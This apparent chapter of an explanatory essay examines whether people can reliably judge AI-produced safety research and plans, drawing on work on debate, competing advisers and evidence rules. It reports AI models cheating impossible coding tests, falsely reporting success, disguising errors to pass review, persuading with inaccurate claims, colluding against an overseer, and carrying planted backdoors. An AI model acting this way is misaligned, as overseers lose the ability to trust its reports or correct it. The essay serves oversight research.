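AI systems increasingly do research, including research on whether future AI systems will be safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this work could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. A central reason is that training on human approval, like the audit penalties described earlier, removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

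The argument applies to tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a larger one. It does not apply to tasks like checking whether a program runs, where the standard is clear.

Concentrating the mistakes in this way doesn't by itself make approved work less reliable. Suppose 50 of 100 research reports each contain one serious error. In 40 of them, it is a kind of error that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and in the other 10, reviewers catch it only 10% of the time. Training then cuts the noticeable errors from 40 to 4. Whether approved work becomes less reliable depends on what replaces the other 36.

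| | Noticeable errors | Subtle errors | Errors that pass review | Approved reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 10 | 13 | 21% |
| Training corrects all 36 | 4 | 10 | 9.4 | 10% |
| Training corrects 18 and makes 18 subtle | 4 | 28 | 25.6 | 27% |

If training corrects all 36, subtle errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain, but approval is a better sign of quality than before. If it corrects half and disguises the other half, there are fewer errors in total and reviewers find far fewer of them, but almost twice as many pass review. With these numbers, approved reports are less reliable than before if training disguises more than about 11 of the 36.

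In Wen and colleagues' experiment on stories, readers accepted more wrong answers after RLHF while correctness barely changed, which resembles disguise. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected version of the experiment, accuracy rose, which resembles correction. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI safety research to be closer to disguise, because reviewers often lack the equivalent of the full story.

They also give reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research. An AI system can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see the name. Future arguments may be too complex for people to follow. AI systems also produce far more work than people do, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

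Reports may also share errors, because many of them may come from copies of the same model. Suppose ten papers each contain a result that is twice as likely if a new system is safe as if it isn't. Together they multiply the odds of safety by 1,024 if they are independent, but if they all rest on one doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, which only doubles the odds. A reviewer who finds no mistake in any of the papers could still be far too confident by treating them as independent.

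Scientists in other fields often correct such mistakes when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't rely on this, because the failed experiment might be the release of a dangerous system.

The evidence from early 2026 models shows that they sometimes present bad work as good, but it doesn't show that review concentrates errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Evaluators knew about these cases because they had made the tasks impossible. To measure how many errors escape review, experimenters need research questions whose answers they know but the reviewers don't.

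Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking such questions from work that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, and from research finished too recently for the model to have learned the results in training. They also propose that one team should have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

Researchers could use the first kind of question to test the argument directly. They could train a system on non-experts' approval and have experts count its mistakes before and after. The argument would be seriously weakened if the mistakes that non-experts miss declined about as fast as those they catch. It would also be weaker if training on easily checked tasks made the system reliable on tasks that people judge badly, or if reviewers caught as large a share of errors in AI research as in human research. If experts found more errors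 in approved work after training while non-experts reported fewer, the system would have learned to disguise its mistakes.

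## Is it easier to make a persuasive case for a good option than for a bad one?

A system trained to win the head of IT's approval can do so with a good plan or with a bad plan that looks good. If the good plan takes less effort, training will mostly produce good plans, and an attractive presentation will be evidence of quality. If the bad plan that looks good takes less effort, training will produce bad plans that she can't tell from good ones. Researchers have argued about which is easier mainly in the context of AI safety research, because many of them hope that AI systems will do most of that research and people will only have to judge it.

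In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building a system just capable enough to help people find better alignment methods, instead of trying to solve the whole problem in advance. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Later that year, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that a central premise of the plan was that "evaluation is easier than generation", meaning that judging a piece of research takes much less effort than producing it.

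### Counting the proposals that fool people

In the online discussion of Leike's first essay, critics objected that rewarding research for looking promising also rewards research that fools the reviewer. One participant suggested that among all possible texts of 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters), perhaps 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A proposal drawn at random from the promising ones would then have about one chance in 10^30 of being correct.

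Longer reviews would help less than one might expect. By the same line of argument, there would be perhaps 2^300 persuasive proposals during training, when reviews are short, and 2^150 if an expert could think about each one for five years. Even then, persuasive proposals would outnumber correct ones by about a quadrillion to one.

This count is misleading because no system draws proposals at random. When a computer multiplies two 50-digit numbers, nearly 10^100 numbers have the right length to look plausible and only one is correct, but the computer gives the correct one every time because it does the multiplication.

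Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, similarly objected that if the count were decisive, almost everything human researchers wrote that looked good would be wrong too. He suggested asking instead how hard it would be for a dishonest human expert to fool a reviewer.

His critics answered that the count leaves out an advantage people have. Human researchers can observe their own reasoning and trust the process that led to a proposal, and people find it harder to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. An AI system's reasoning may be so unlike ours that it can more easily invent a readable justification afterward than reason that way from the start.

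AI proposals may still be good despite this count, but only if something other than looking good favours the correct ones. Each bit of selection halves the candidates, so narrowing 2^200 candidates to 2^100 takes 100 bits, and a reviewer who has accepted all 2^200 can't supply any. For the computer, the rules of multiplication provide the equivalent selection. An AI system might get some from imitating human researchers, whose proposals contain honest mistakes but rarely mistakes chosen to escape notice. One participant in the discussion therefore argued that the problem arises mainly when developers train a system on people's ratings of its research, and that a system trained only to imitate existing research could still speed up the work.

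### How much does a longer review help?

In his main reply, Christiano agreed that fooling people is easier when the evaluation is short. But he thought it "rapidly becomes easier to just do good work" when the evaluation is long and equally well-informed critics can point out holes, though this depends on the kind of work.

A simple model shows what his argument depends on. Suppose critics check a migration plan several times. Each check exposes a bad plan 20% of the time and wrongly condemns a good plan 1% of the time, and the results are independent. The last column of the table instead assumes that half of the bad plans have a fault no check can find, so those plans pass as often as good ones.

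| Checks | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio if half of bad plans have an undetectable fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 97% | 51% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 82% | 1% | 71 | 2.0 |

If the critics can find every kind of fault, surviving 20 checks multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 71. If half of the bad plans have undetectable faults, surviving any number of checks can't more than double those odds. If a presenter learned to produce only undetectable faults, surviving the checks wouldn't change the odds.

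Leike conceded part of the critics' case in the discussion. He doubted that people working alone could reliably reject every bad proposal, but was more hopeful about people who use AI systems to help them find flaws. His later essay mentions an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws.

He also argued that reviewers can be strict because an AI system can always write more proposals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are good. A lenient reviewer accepts 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, while a strict reviewer accepts 10 good ones and 1 bad one. If the strict reviewer needs 90 good proposals, she can ask for 9,000 and will accept 9 bad ones instead of 90. This works only if being strict removes a larger share of the bad proposals a lenient reviewer would accept than of the good ones, which again requires that she can tell them apart.

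Others in the discussion thought that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments, and pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography. One participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand. On this view, evaluation looks easy only after people have done the hard work of learning what to look for. The reply was that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is still easier than inventing it.

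### Which work is easy to check?

The answer varies with the task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Leike adds that sports spectators can tell who is winning even if they could never play at that level, and that buyers can compare smartphones without knowing how to make one.

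He also gives examples where checking is hard. Most buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them, and the market is full of poor products. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature.

Leike's evidence on academic research comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. A paper may take over 1,000 hours to write, and a committee spends about 12 hours reviewing it, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. That is only 14.5 percentage points above the 62.5% agreement expected if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because they could agree by favoring the same polished prose.

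Leike warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than ordinary work. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it, a hidden way to change its behaviour. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would read the training code and find nothing wrong. If she suspected the code was dangerous to run, she might find it easier to write her own version than to make sure this one was safe.

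John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks hard cases are the norm. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this question. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his refrigerator, he would find faults that he would gladly have paid to fix. Because he doesn't notice these faults when he shops, the manufacturer has no reason to fix them. He expects research done by AI systems to have the same kind of fault, since the people who order it won't know what to look for.

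Wentworth's other examples are closer to the hospital's situation. A customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor can try to prove mathematically that it does what she wants, but stating exactly what she wants may take as much work as writing the code. Sometimes even the outcome doesn't show whose work was good. If 100 people each build one part of an expensive machine and the machine fails, none of them may be able to tell whether their own part was at fault.

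Readers replied that a refrigerator can be worth buying even if an expert could improve it, and that people would get little done if they couldn't rely on work they don't fully understand. One pointed out that a careful reviewer can send back any code she can't follow, so the danger comes only from code she thinks she understands.

Both sides can be right, because a single product has some properties that are easy to check and others that are hard. A buyer soon learns whether a refrigerator keeps milk cold, but not whether its compressor will fail in nine years. The head of IT can count the records in the new database on Monday morning, but she may not find out for months that some old-format records have lost their allergy warnings. Anyone trying to persuade her will work on improving the count, because a bad count would be hard to explain away, but they needn't work on the allergy warnings.

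Alignment research includes work that is easier to evaluate and work that is harder to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith considers conceptual research harder to evaluate than experiments. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in 2026 chose to automate fixes for known faults, such as deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), partly because public benchmarks can measure success. They contrast this with harder tasks, such as getting a model to reveal everything it knows. Success on the measurable tasks is therefore weak evidence about the "fuzzy" ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

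### What makes an AI system persuasive?

Experiments on people can show whether an AI system persuades better when it tells the truth. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. The researchers used an AI model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and validated it against professional fact-checkers.

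The model moved opinions most when it was instructed to supply facts and evidence. The shift was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply instructed to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the arguments to the participant added less than half a point. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

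Most of the claims were accurate, with 81% scoring above the midpoint of the accuracy scale. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply that a reward model predicted would persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
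| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Telling one model to use made-up information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

When instructed to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The fact-heavy conversations therefore contained about 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims in the others.

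Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that false claims themselves made conversations more persuasive. Among conversations with equal numbers of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. The model told to make things up was no more persuasive either, though this is a weak test because the instruction barely changed its accuracy. The most likely explanation is that a model runs out of solid facts as it makes more claims, and that participants didn't discount the weaker claims enough to cancel the persuasive gain from making more of them.

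This experiment can't show whether the better side of an argument is easier to defend, since most political questions have no agreed answer. But its results suggest that a plan with 25 specific claims will probably impress the head of IT more than one with 10, even if a larger share of the 25 are wrong.

Other experiments used questions with known answers. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this better than people who earned bonuses for succeeding, both when it argued for right answers, which raised quiz takers' scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model that could invent things persuaded students of false answers about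 as often as true ones.

The truth seems to have a larger advantage when the persuader can't invent things. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, but its ability to raise belief fell sharply when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. The theory of disclosure predicts roughly this result, because a presenter that has to stick to the truth can say less in favor of a bad option.

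### Two presenters with opposite interests

In the political experiment, nobody was there to challenge the model's weaker claims. A second presenter that gains when the first fails would have a reason to challenge them.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assume, as in the basic theory of disclosure, that presenters can't state anything false. When there are several presenters, the overseer may reach the right decision even if she takes everything they say at face value and doesn't consider what they might have left out.

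Suppose the hospital has run ten rehearsals and three succeeded. One AI system earns reward if the head of IT accepts the plan, so it shows her the three successes. If she believes what she sees and infers nothing from what the system leaves out, she accepts. Now suppose a second system is added that earns reward if she refuses. It shows her the seven failures, and she refuses. If nine rehearsals had succeeded, the second system could have shown her only one failure, and the first would have shown her nine successes.

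The argument works whenever, for each wrong decision the decision-maker could make, some presenter would gain from correcting it. If she is about to make a mistake, that presenter will give her the facts that change her mind. She doesn't need to know which presenter to believe or what each one wants.

Having two rivals isn't enough to meet that condition. Suppose two AI systems propose different migration plans, each is rewarded only if she picks its plan, and the best choice is to keep the old database. Each system will expose weaknesses in the other's plan, but neither gains by showing that she should refuse both. The presenters must also know the relevant facts. If neither has noticed the old-format records, their rivalry won't reveal the problem.

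In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Debate could also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose one system says that all 200,000 patient records will convert correctly. The head of IT can't read them all, but the opposing system can look for one that won't, and she then has to check only that record. If the opponent searches thoroughly and finds none, the claim is probably true. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only one small step can get correct answers to questions far beyond her own ability.

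In practice, a debater can defend a false conclusion with an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, the opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument fails, and the judge may take this as a sign that the argument is sound. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a variant of debate meant to avoid this. The opponent states how likely each step is to be true and doesn't have to locate the faulty one.

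### Does debate help people judge?

Early experiments compared debate with a single adviser. The experimenters assigned the adviser an answer to argue for, and half the time that answer was wrong. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, people who had read a long story argued about it in front of judges who hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser.

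Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate each other in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas the worry about a lone persuader is that greater skill makes judges less accurate. This suggests that persuasive skill helps the truthful side more when both sides have it.

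Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of question, with language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with an assigned adviser on all of them. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. On other tasks the results were mixed.

A method for judging an adviser's answers is useful only if it makes the judge more accurate than always agreeing would. This is easy when the adviser is wrong half the time, because a judge who always agrees is also wrong half the time. Real AI systems, however, choose which answer to defend and are usually right. If a system is right 90% of the time, the head of IT can be 90% accurate by always agreeing with it, and a debate that left her 84% accurate would make her decisions worse. Improving on simple agreement gets harder as the system becomes more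 accurate.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) made this harder comparison in *Confirmation Bias*. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an old model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, still no better than always accepting the model's answer.

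People had much more time in the main experiment. For each of 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, 106 freelancers first saw an answer from GPT-4. They knew that its answers were usually, but not always, correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

The suggestions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them were right 74% of the time. Agreeing with GPT-4 every time would have given 75%. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

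The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong, though less so than when they were right. Many wrote that they trusted the answer more because they had found nothing to contradict it. This is reasonable only to the extent that a search would have exposed a mistake. If 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer one time in ten, finding nothing should raise someone's confidence in an answer from 75% to only 77%.

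Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the factual questions, people were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives her 65 right answers. A model that is right 70% of the time gets 70. If she answers her 30 and copies the model on the others, she gets 79 without spotting any of the model's mistakes. This advantage disappears if the model also correctly answers every question she knows.

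These results don't show that debate fails, because neither experiment let the two sides answer each other over several rounds, and the judges were amateurs on difficult subjects. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that chose its own answer. The early debate experiments therefore show that an opponent helps against an adviser who is often wrong, but they provide little evidence on whether it helps judges catch the rare mistakes of one who is usually right.

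### Several advisers with different biases

Debate sets up a direct conflict between two systems. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether ordinary competition between AI companies could have a similar effect. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems. Each gives good advice, except that it favours the drugs of the company that paid for it. None of them is trustworthy alone, but they are biased towards different companies' drugs.

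The hospital could be in the same position with three database suppliers, each of which provides an AI adviser. Suppose each adviser's payoff is the value to the hospital of the database it buys, plus 6 points if the hospital buys from that adviser's supplier. Exactly one adviser gets the 6 points whatever the hospital buys, so the average of the three payoffs is always the value to the hospital plus 2.

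Suppose the advice leads the head of IT to choices worth 5 on average, when full information would get her 8. Full information would also raise the advisers' average payoff by 3, so at least one adviser would gain from it, and that adviser could tell her everything. The situation is therefore not an equilibrium, and in any equilibrium she must do as well as she would with full information.

The general result allows any weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, not just the simple average. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the payoffs. If one of these averages matches the overseer's interests to within ε, apart from a constant, she ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned adviser, even if she doesn't know the weights. Adding advisers can only make such a match more likely.

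The proof needs strong assumptions. A single adviser must be able to tell her everything she needs to choose well. Each adviser must commit in advance to rules for how it will respond, as a company does when it releases a fixed model, and she must understand these rules and draw correct conclusions from them. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" and say it depends on computationally implausible behaviour.

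They relax one assumption by having the overseer try all the advisers and then use only the one that serves her best. An adviser she would otherwise reject can then get her to choose it by being slightly more useful than the current favourite. In small simulations of this version, adding a second adviser considerably improved her results in most cases.

The researchers also tested whether a good weighted average is likely to exist. In one test, an AI model rated films under 100 differently worded instructions, and the researchers compared its ratings with the average ratings of real viewers. The best weighted combination had 71% to 75% less squared error than the ratings from the best single instruction, depending on how the weights were restricted. In a test on moral judgements, where an AI model also stood in for the human, the reduction was about 52%. The simple average of the film ratings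 was worse than the ratings from the best single instruction, so an overseer who took a vote among her advisers might do worse than by relying on one good adviser.

Biases that all the advisers share don't cancel out. Suppose each of the hospital's three advisers also gets 4 extra points when the hospital chooses a single-weekend switch, because the people who rated them in training liked quick plans. The advisers' average payoff is now the value to the hospital plus 2 for a gradual switch and plus 6 for a weekend switch. Competition no longer protects the hospital from a weekend switch that is up to 4 points worse for it. Adding ten advisers with the same training wouldn't change this, but adding one with an equal bias against weekend switches would restore the protection.

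Rivals trained by different companies may still share such biases, since most companies train on human approval and human raters tend to like the same things. Advisers can also share a gap in their knowledge. If none of them knows about the old-format records, the perfectly aligned adviser in the comparison wouldn't know about them either, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the head of IT a better result than that adviser could provide.

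Collusion is a separate danger, because the theorem considers only what each adviser would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose there are two suppliers, and adviser A gets 10 points for a sale while adviser B gets 2. A weighted average of their payoffs still matches the hospital's interests if B gets five sixths of the weight. If B's database is worth 3 points more to the hospital, honest advice leads it to buy from B. If it buys from A instead, A gains 7 points and B loses 5. A can pay B 6 points to keep quiet, which leaves both advisers better off and the hospital 3 points worse off. If one company owned both advisers and counted only their combined payoff, no payment would be necessary.

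## Which rules and checks make a good presentation hard to fake?

Competition between advisers can fail, and many overseers have only one AI system to ask. The head of IT can still decide what evidence her system must show, what to conclude when something is missing, and how to check the rest. Each measure restores a condition that makes a good presentation informative. Most of the support comes from proofs and experiments on people, because few researchers have tried these measures on AI presenters.

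### Deciding in advance what counts as evidence

Evidence the system can't forge may still mislead the head of IT if the system chooses which part of it she sees. Suppose five rehearsal tests cover allergies, prescriptions, laboratory results, appointments and billing. A plan is equally likely to pass or fail each test, and it is worth accepting if it passes at least three. She has time to read only two results, and the system picks them.

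If she accepts any plan presented with two passes, she accepts every good plan but also every plan that passed exactly two tests, which is the wrong decision for 10 of the 32 possible sets of results. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows that she can do better by fixing in advance which pairs of passes she will accept. She could put the three clinical tests in one group and the two administrative tests in another, and accept a plan only if both passes come from the same group. Any plan with at least three passes has two in the same group, so she still accepts every good plan. Of the ten plans with exactly two passes, she now wrongly accepts only the four whose passes are in the same group.

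| Rule | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Wrong decisions out of 32 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two passes | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Two tests next to each other on the list | 15 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Two tests from the same group | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 | 4 |

Every rule leads to at least four mistakes. The grouping works because a bad plan has fewer acceptable pairs of passes. It may still look arbitrary, because a pass on billing is just as real when it comes with a pass on allergies.

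A similar adjustment applies to scores. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the overseer can check only one of two qualities. Suppose a plan has one score for completeness and one for speed, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants plans whose scores add up to at least 1. If the system shows her the plan's better score, requiring that score to be at least 2/3 instead of 0.5 cuts her mistakes from one in four to one in six. A plan whose better score is 0.6 has only a one in three chance of being good enough, because the other score lies between 0 and 0.6 and needs to be at least 0.4. The chance reaches a half when the better score is 2/3.

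An overseer who chooses what to check can make fewer mistakes by choosing at random. Suppose there are three tests, she wants plans that pass at least two, and she can look at only one result. She asks the system to name two tests that the plan passed, and only then picks one of them at random to check. A plan that passed only one test gets through half the time, so she is wrong in 19% of cases, compared with 25% under the best rule without a random choice.

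In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) tested whether it matters who chooses the check. They had 192 people play a card game for 30 rounds. The presenter held two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and always wanted the overseer to accept the hand. The overseer earned a point for accepting a hand that added up to at least 11 or refusing a lower one. The presenter reported both numbers, truthfully or not, and the overseer then saw one card. The presenter chose which card to show in half the sessions, and the overseer chose in the other half.

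Overseers decided correctly 76.7% of the time when presenters chose the card and 78.2% of the time when overseers chose it, which is not a significant difference. Presenters almost always showed their higher card. Overseers checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, although checking it more often would have served them better.

A fixed rule would have beaten both groups. When presenters chose which card to show, an overseer who accepted only if the presenter claimed a good hand and showed a card of at least 7 would have been right 82.2% of the time. When overseers chose which card to check, an overseer who checked the higher claim and accepted only if it was true and at least 7 would have been right 84.8% of the time. Both results are more than 99% of the best possible against these presenters. The rule is also hard to exploit. Even if every presenter took full advantage of it, the overseer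 would make mistakes on only 15 of the 81 possible hands. Having a good rule therefore seems to matter more than controlling the check, at least in this game, where all the presenters were people.

### When does an overseer need to bind herself?

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when an overseer must choose between accepting and refusing, there is always an equilibrium in which she is willing to follow the best rule after seeing the evidence. The rule can therefore work even if she is free to change her mind. But the same situation usually also has worse equilibria, and people often stray from the best rule, so writing it down can still help.

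Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) prove a similar result for ratings in *Evidence Games*. In their example, a dean wants to pay each professor what he is worth. Half of the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. If the dean makes no promise, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The others show nothing and get 50, their average value.

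The dean would gain nothing by promising to reward professors who admit bad news. To get them to admit it, he would have to pay them at least as much as those who show nothing, although they are worth half as much. Any gap between the two salaries would move at least one of them further from the right amount.

The result requires a presenter that always wants a higher rating, can reveal all or part of its evidence, and tells the whole truth when it would gain nothing by leaving something out. An AI system trained on ratings plausibly meets the first condition. If a presenter wants a moderate rating instead, the evaluator can sometimes do better by promising in advance how it will respond to the evidence. Suppose a dean sets professors' salaries. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad evidence and are worth 30 but would like to be paid 50. Without a promise,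 the professors with bad evidence hide it, and the dean pays everyone the average of 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, both salaries are 20 away from what a professor with bad evidence wants, so he gains nothing by hiding it. The dean's error falls from 15 for every professor to 0 for those with bad evidence and 10 for those with none.

A promise can also matter when the overseer has three choices: run a pilot, go ahead in full, or refuse. Glazer and Rubinstein give a numerical example that fits the hospital. Suppose 60 of 100 plans have a fault and need a pilot, while 40 are sound and should go ahead in full. A system with a faulty plan can show or hide a report of the fault, while a system with a sound plan has nothing to show. The hospital gains 1 point for each right decision, loses 1 if it confuses the two kinds of plan, and gets 0 if it refuses the plan.

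Her best rule is to pilot every plan that has a fault report and refuse every plan that doesn't. Systems then show their fault reports, because a pilot is better for them than a refusal, and the hospital gains 60 points. But she then knows that all the plans without reports are sound, so she will want to approve them. If systems expected that, they would hide their fault reports, and the hospital would gain only 20 points. To keep the 60 points, she must commit to refusing 40 plans that she knows are sound.

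A hospital could do this through its purchasing policy, and a developer could do it by fixing the rule that assigns rewards during training. These proposals are still theoretical, and none of this work on rules of evidence used an AI presenter.

### Treating a missing item as a failed one

The head of IT could publish a list of standard items, such as a rehearsal report and a count of converted records, and treat any missing item as a failure. Unraveling would then not depend on each reviewer being sceptical enough about missing items. Individual reviewers often aren't, like the players in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

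Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that an overseer should be more sceptical when she expects the presenter to hold more evidence. One presenter has more evidence than another if it could pass for the other by leaving something out. Suppose that, for every such pair, the overseer raises her estimate of how likely she is to face the one with more evidence, relative to the other. Then, in the equilibrium that is best for her, no presenter gets a more favourable response than before, whatever her preferences.

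Rappoport connects this with the "CSI effect", named after a television series about forensic investigators. A 2009 study by Shelton, Kim and Barak found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. Similarly, if the AI system gets free use of a test server, the head of IT should judge its undocumented plans more harshly. The theorem gives no general answer if the system becomes more likely to have one kind of evidence and less likely to have another.

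A presenter that tests in private can also choose how much to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. Suppose one plan in three is good. The head of IT refuses a plan if its chance of working is below 40%, runs a pilot if it is between 40% and 80%, and approves the full migration if it is 80% or more. An independent certifier can confirm only that the system's evidence puts the chance at 50% or more.

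If she could watch the testing, the system would choose a test strict enough that passing plans had an 80% chance of working, because that wins full approval. When it tests in private, it has no reason to be so strict. If she took the certificate to mean 80%, the system could switch to an easier test and collect more certificates without her noticing. In equilibrium, two thirds of plans get the certificate, only half of those are good, and she runs a pilot for each certified plan.

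In Escudé's model, an overseer does best by giving credit only for conclusive proof. A system that gains nothing from partial evidence will investigate until it has the answer, then reveal what it found. Escudé assumes that investigation uses no resources and can settle the question, which might be true of a piece of code but not of a ten-year strategy.

Strict rules also reject good options that nobody can document. Suppose 30 of 100 plans are good, and rehearsing a plan always shows whether it is good. One plan in five, good or bad, can't be rehearsed because the old database won't run on the test server. If the head of IT rejects every plan that hasn't passed a rehearsal, she accepts 24 good plans and rejects the other 6.

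Accepting excuses would not help her find those six, because the systems whose 56 bad plans failed would also say that a rehearsal was impossible. She would then have 76 plans without a report, of which only 6 were good. A log showing that the rehearsal wouldn't start would separate the 20 plans that nobody could test from the 56 that failed, and she could examine the 20 by hand. Without such a log, the rule will disadvantage unusual plans most, because a standard test may not exist for them.

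Rappoport and Escudé offer proofs but don't test them on AI systems. The closest evidence comes from Mahmud and colleagues' games, where an AI presenter mostly switched from making up facts to leaving out real ones once the reader could check what it stated. That suggests readers need a rule about omissions, but the readers in those games didn't apply one.

### Watching the overall mix of verdicts

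An overseer who can't examine each case may still see the totals. Suppose the system grades 100 plans from different departments, 30 of which are good. It has committed to recommending all 30 good plans and 30 of the bad ones, which makes a recommended plan just likely enough to be good for her to accept it. She will notice if it recommends 90 plans, but not if it recommends a different set of 60.

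Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask when a presenter would keep such a promise. They compare a used-car dealer that passes 60 of 100 cars with a school that passes 60 of 100 students. The dealer earns 2 for any car it sells, and an unsold good car is worth 1. It can fail all the good cars and pass bad ones instead, which lets it sell just as many cars and keep the good ones. Buyers who understand this ignore its grades, so the dealer can't credibly tell them anything useful. The school earns 2 when an employer hires a good student and 1 when an employer hires a weak one, so it would lose by passing weak students in place of good ones.

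| Presenter | Total gain if it keeps its promise | Total gain if it swaps good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car dealer | 120 | 150 |
| School | 90 | 60 |
| AI system that earns 1 for any accepted plan | 60 | 60 |

A presenter whose reward doesn't depend on quality gains nothing by recommending a bad option in place of a good one, so Lin and Liu count all its disclosure policies as credible. This helps overseers of systems trained on approval. Without a limit, such a system would recommend all 100 plans. If the head of IT lets it recommend only 30, it can no longer win approval by exaggerating, and it gains nothing by recommending a bad plan over a good one.

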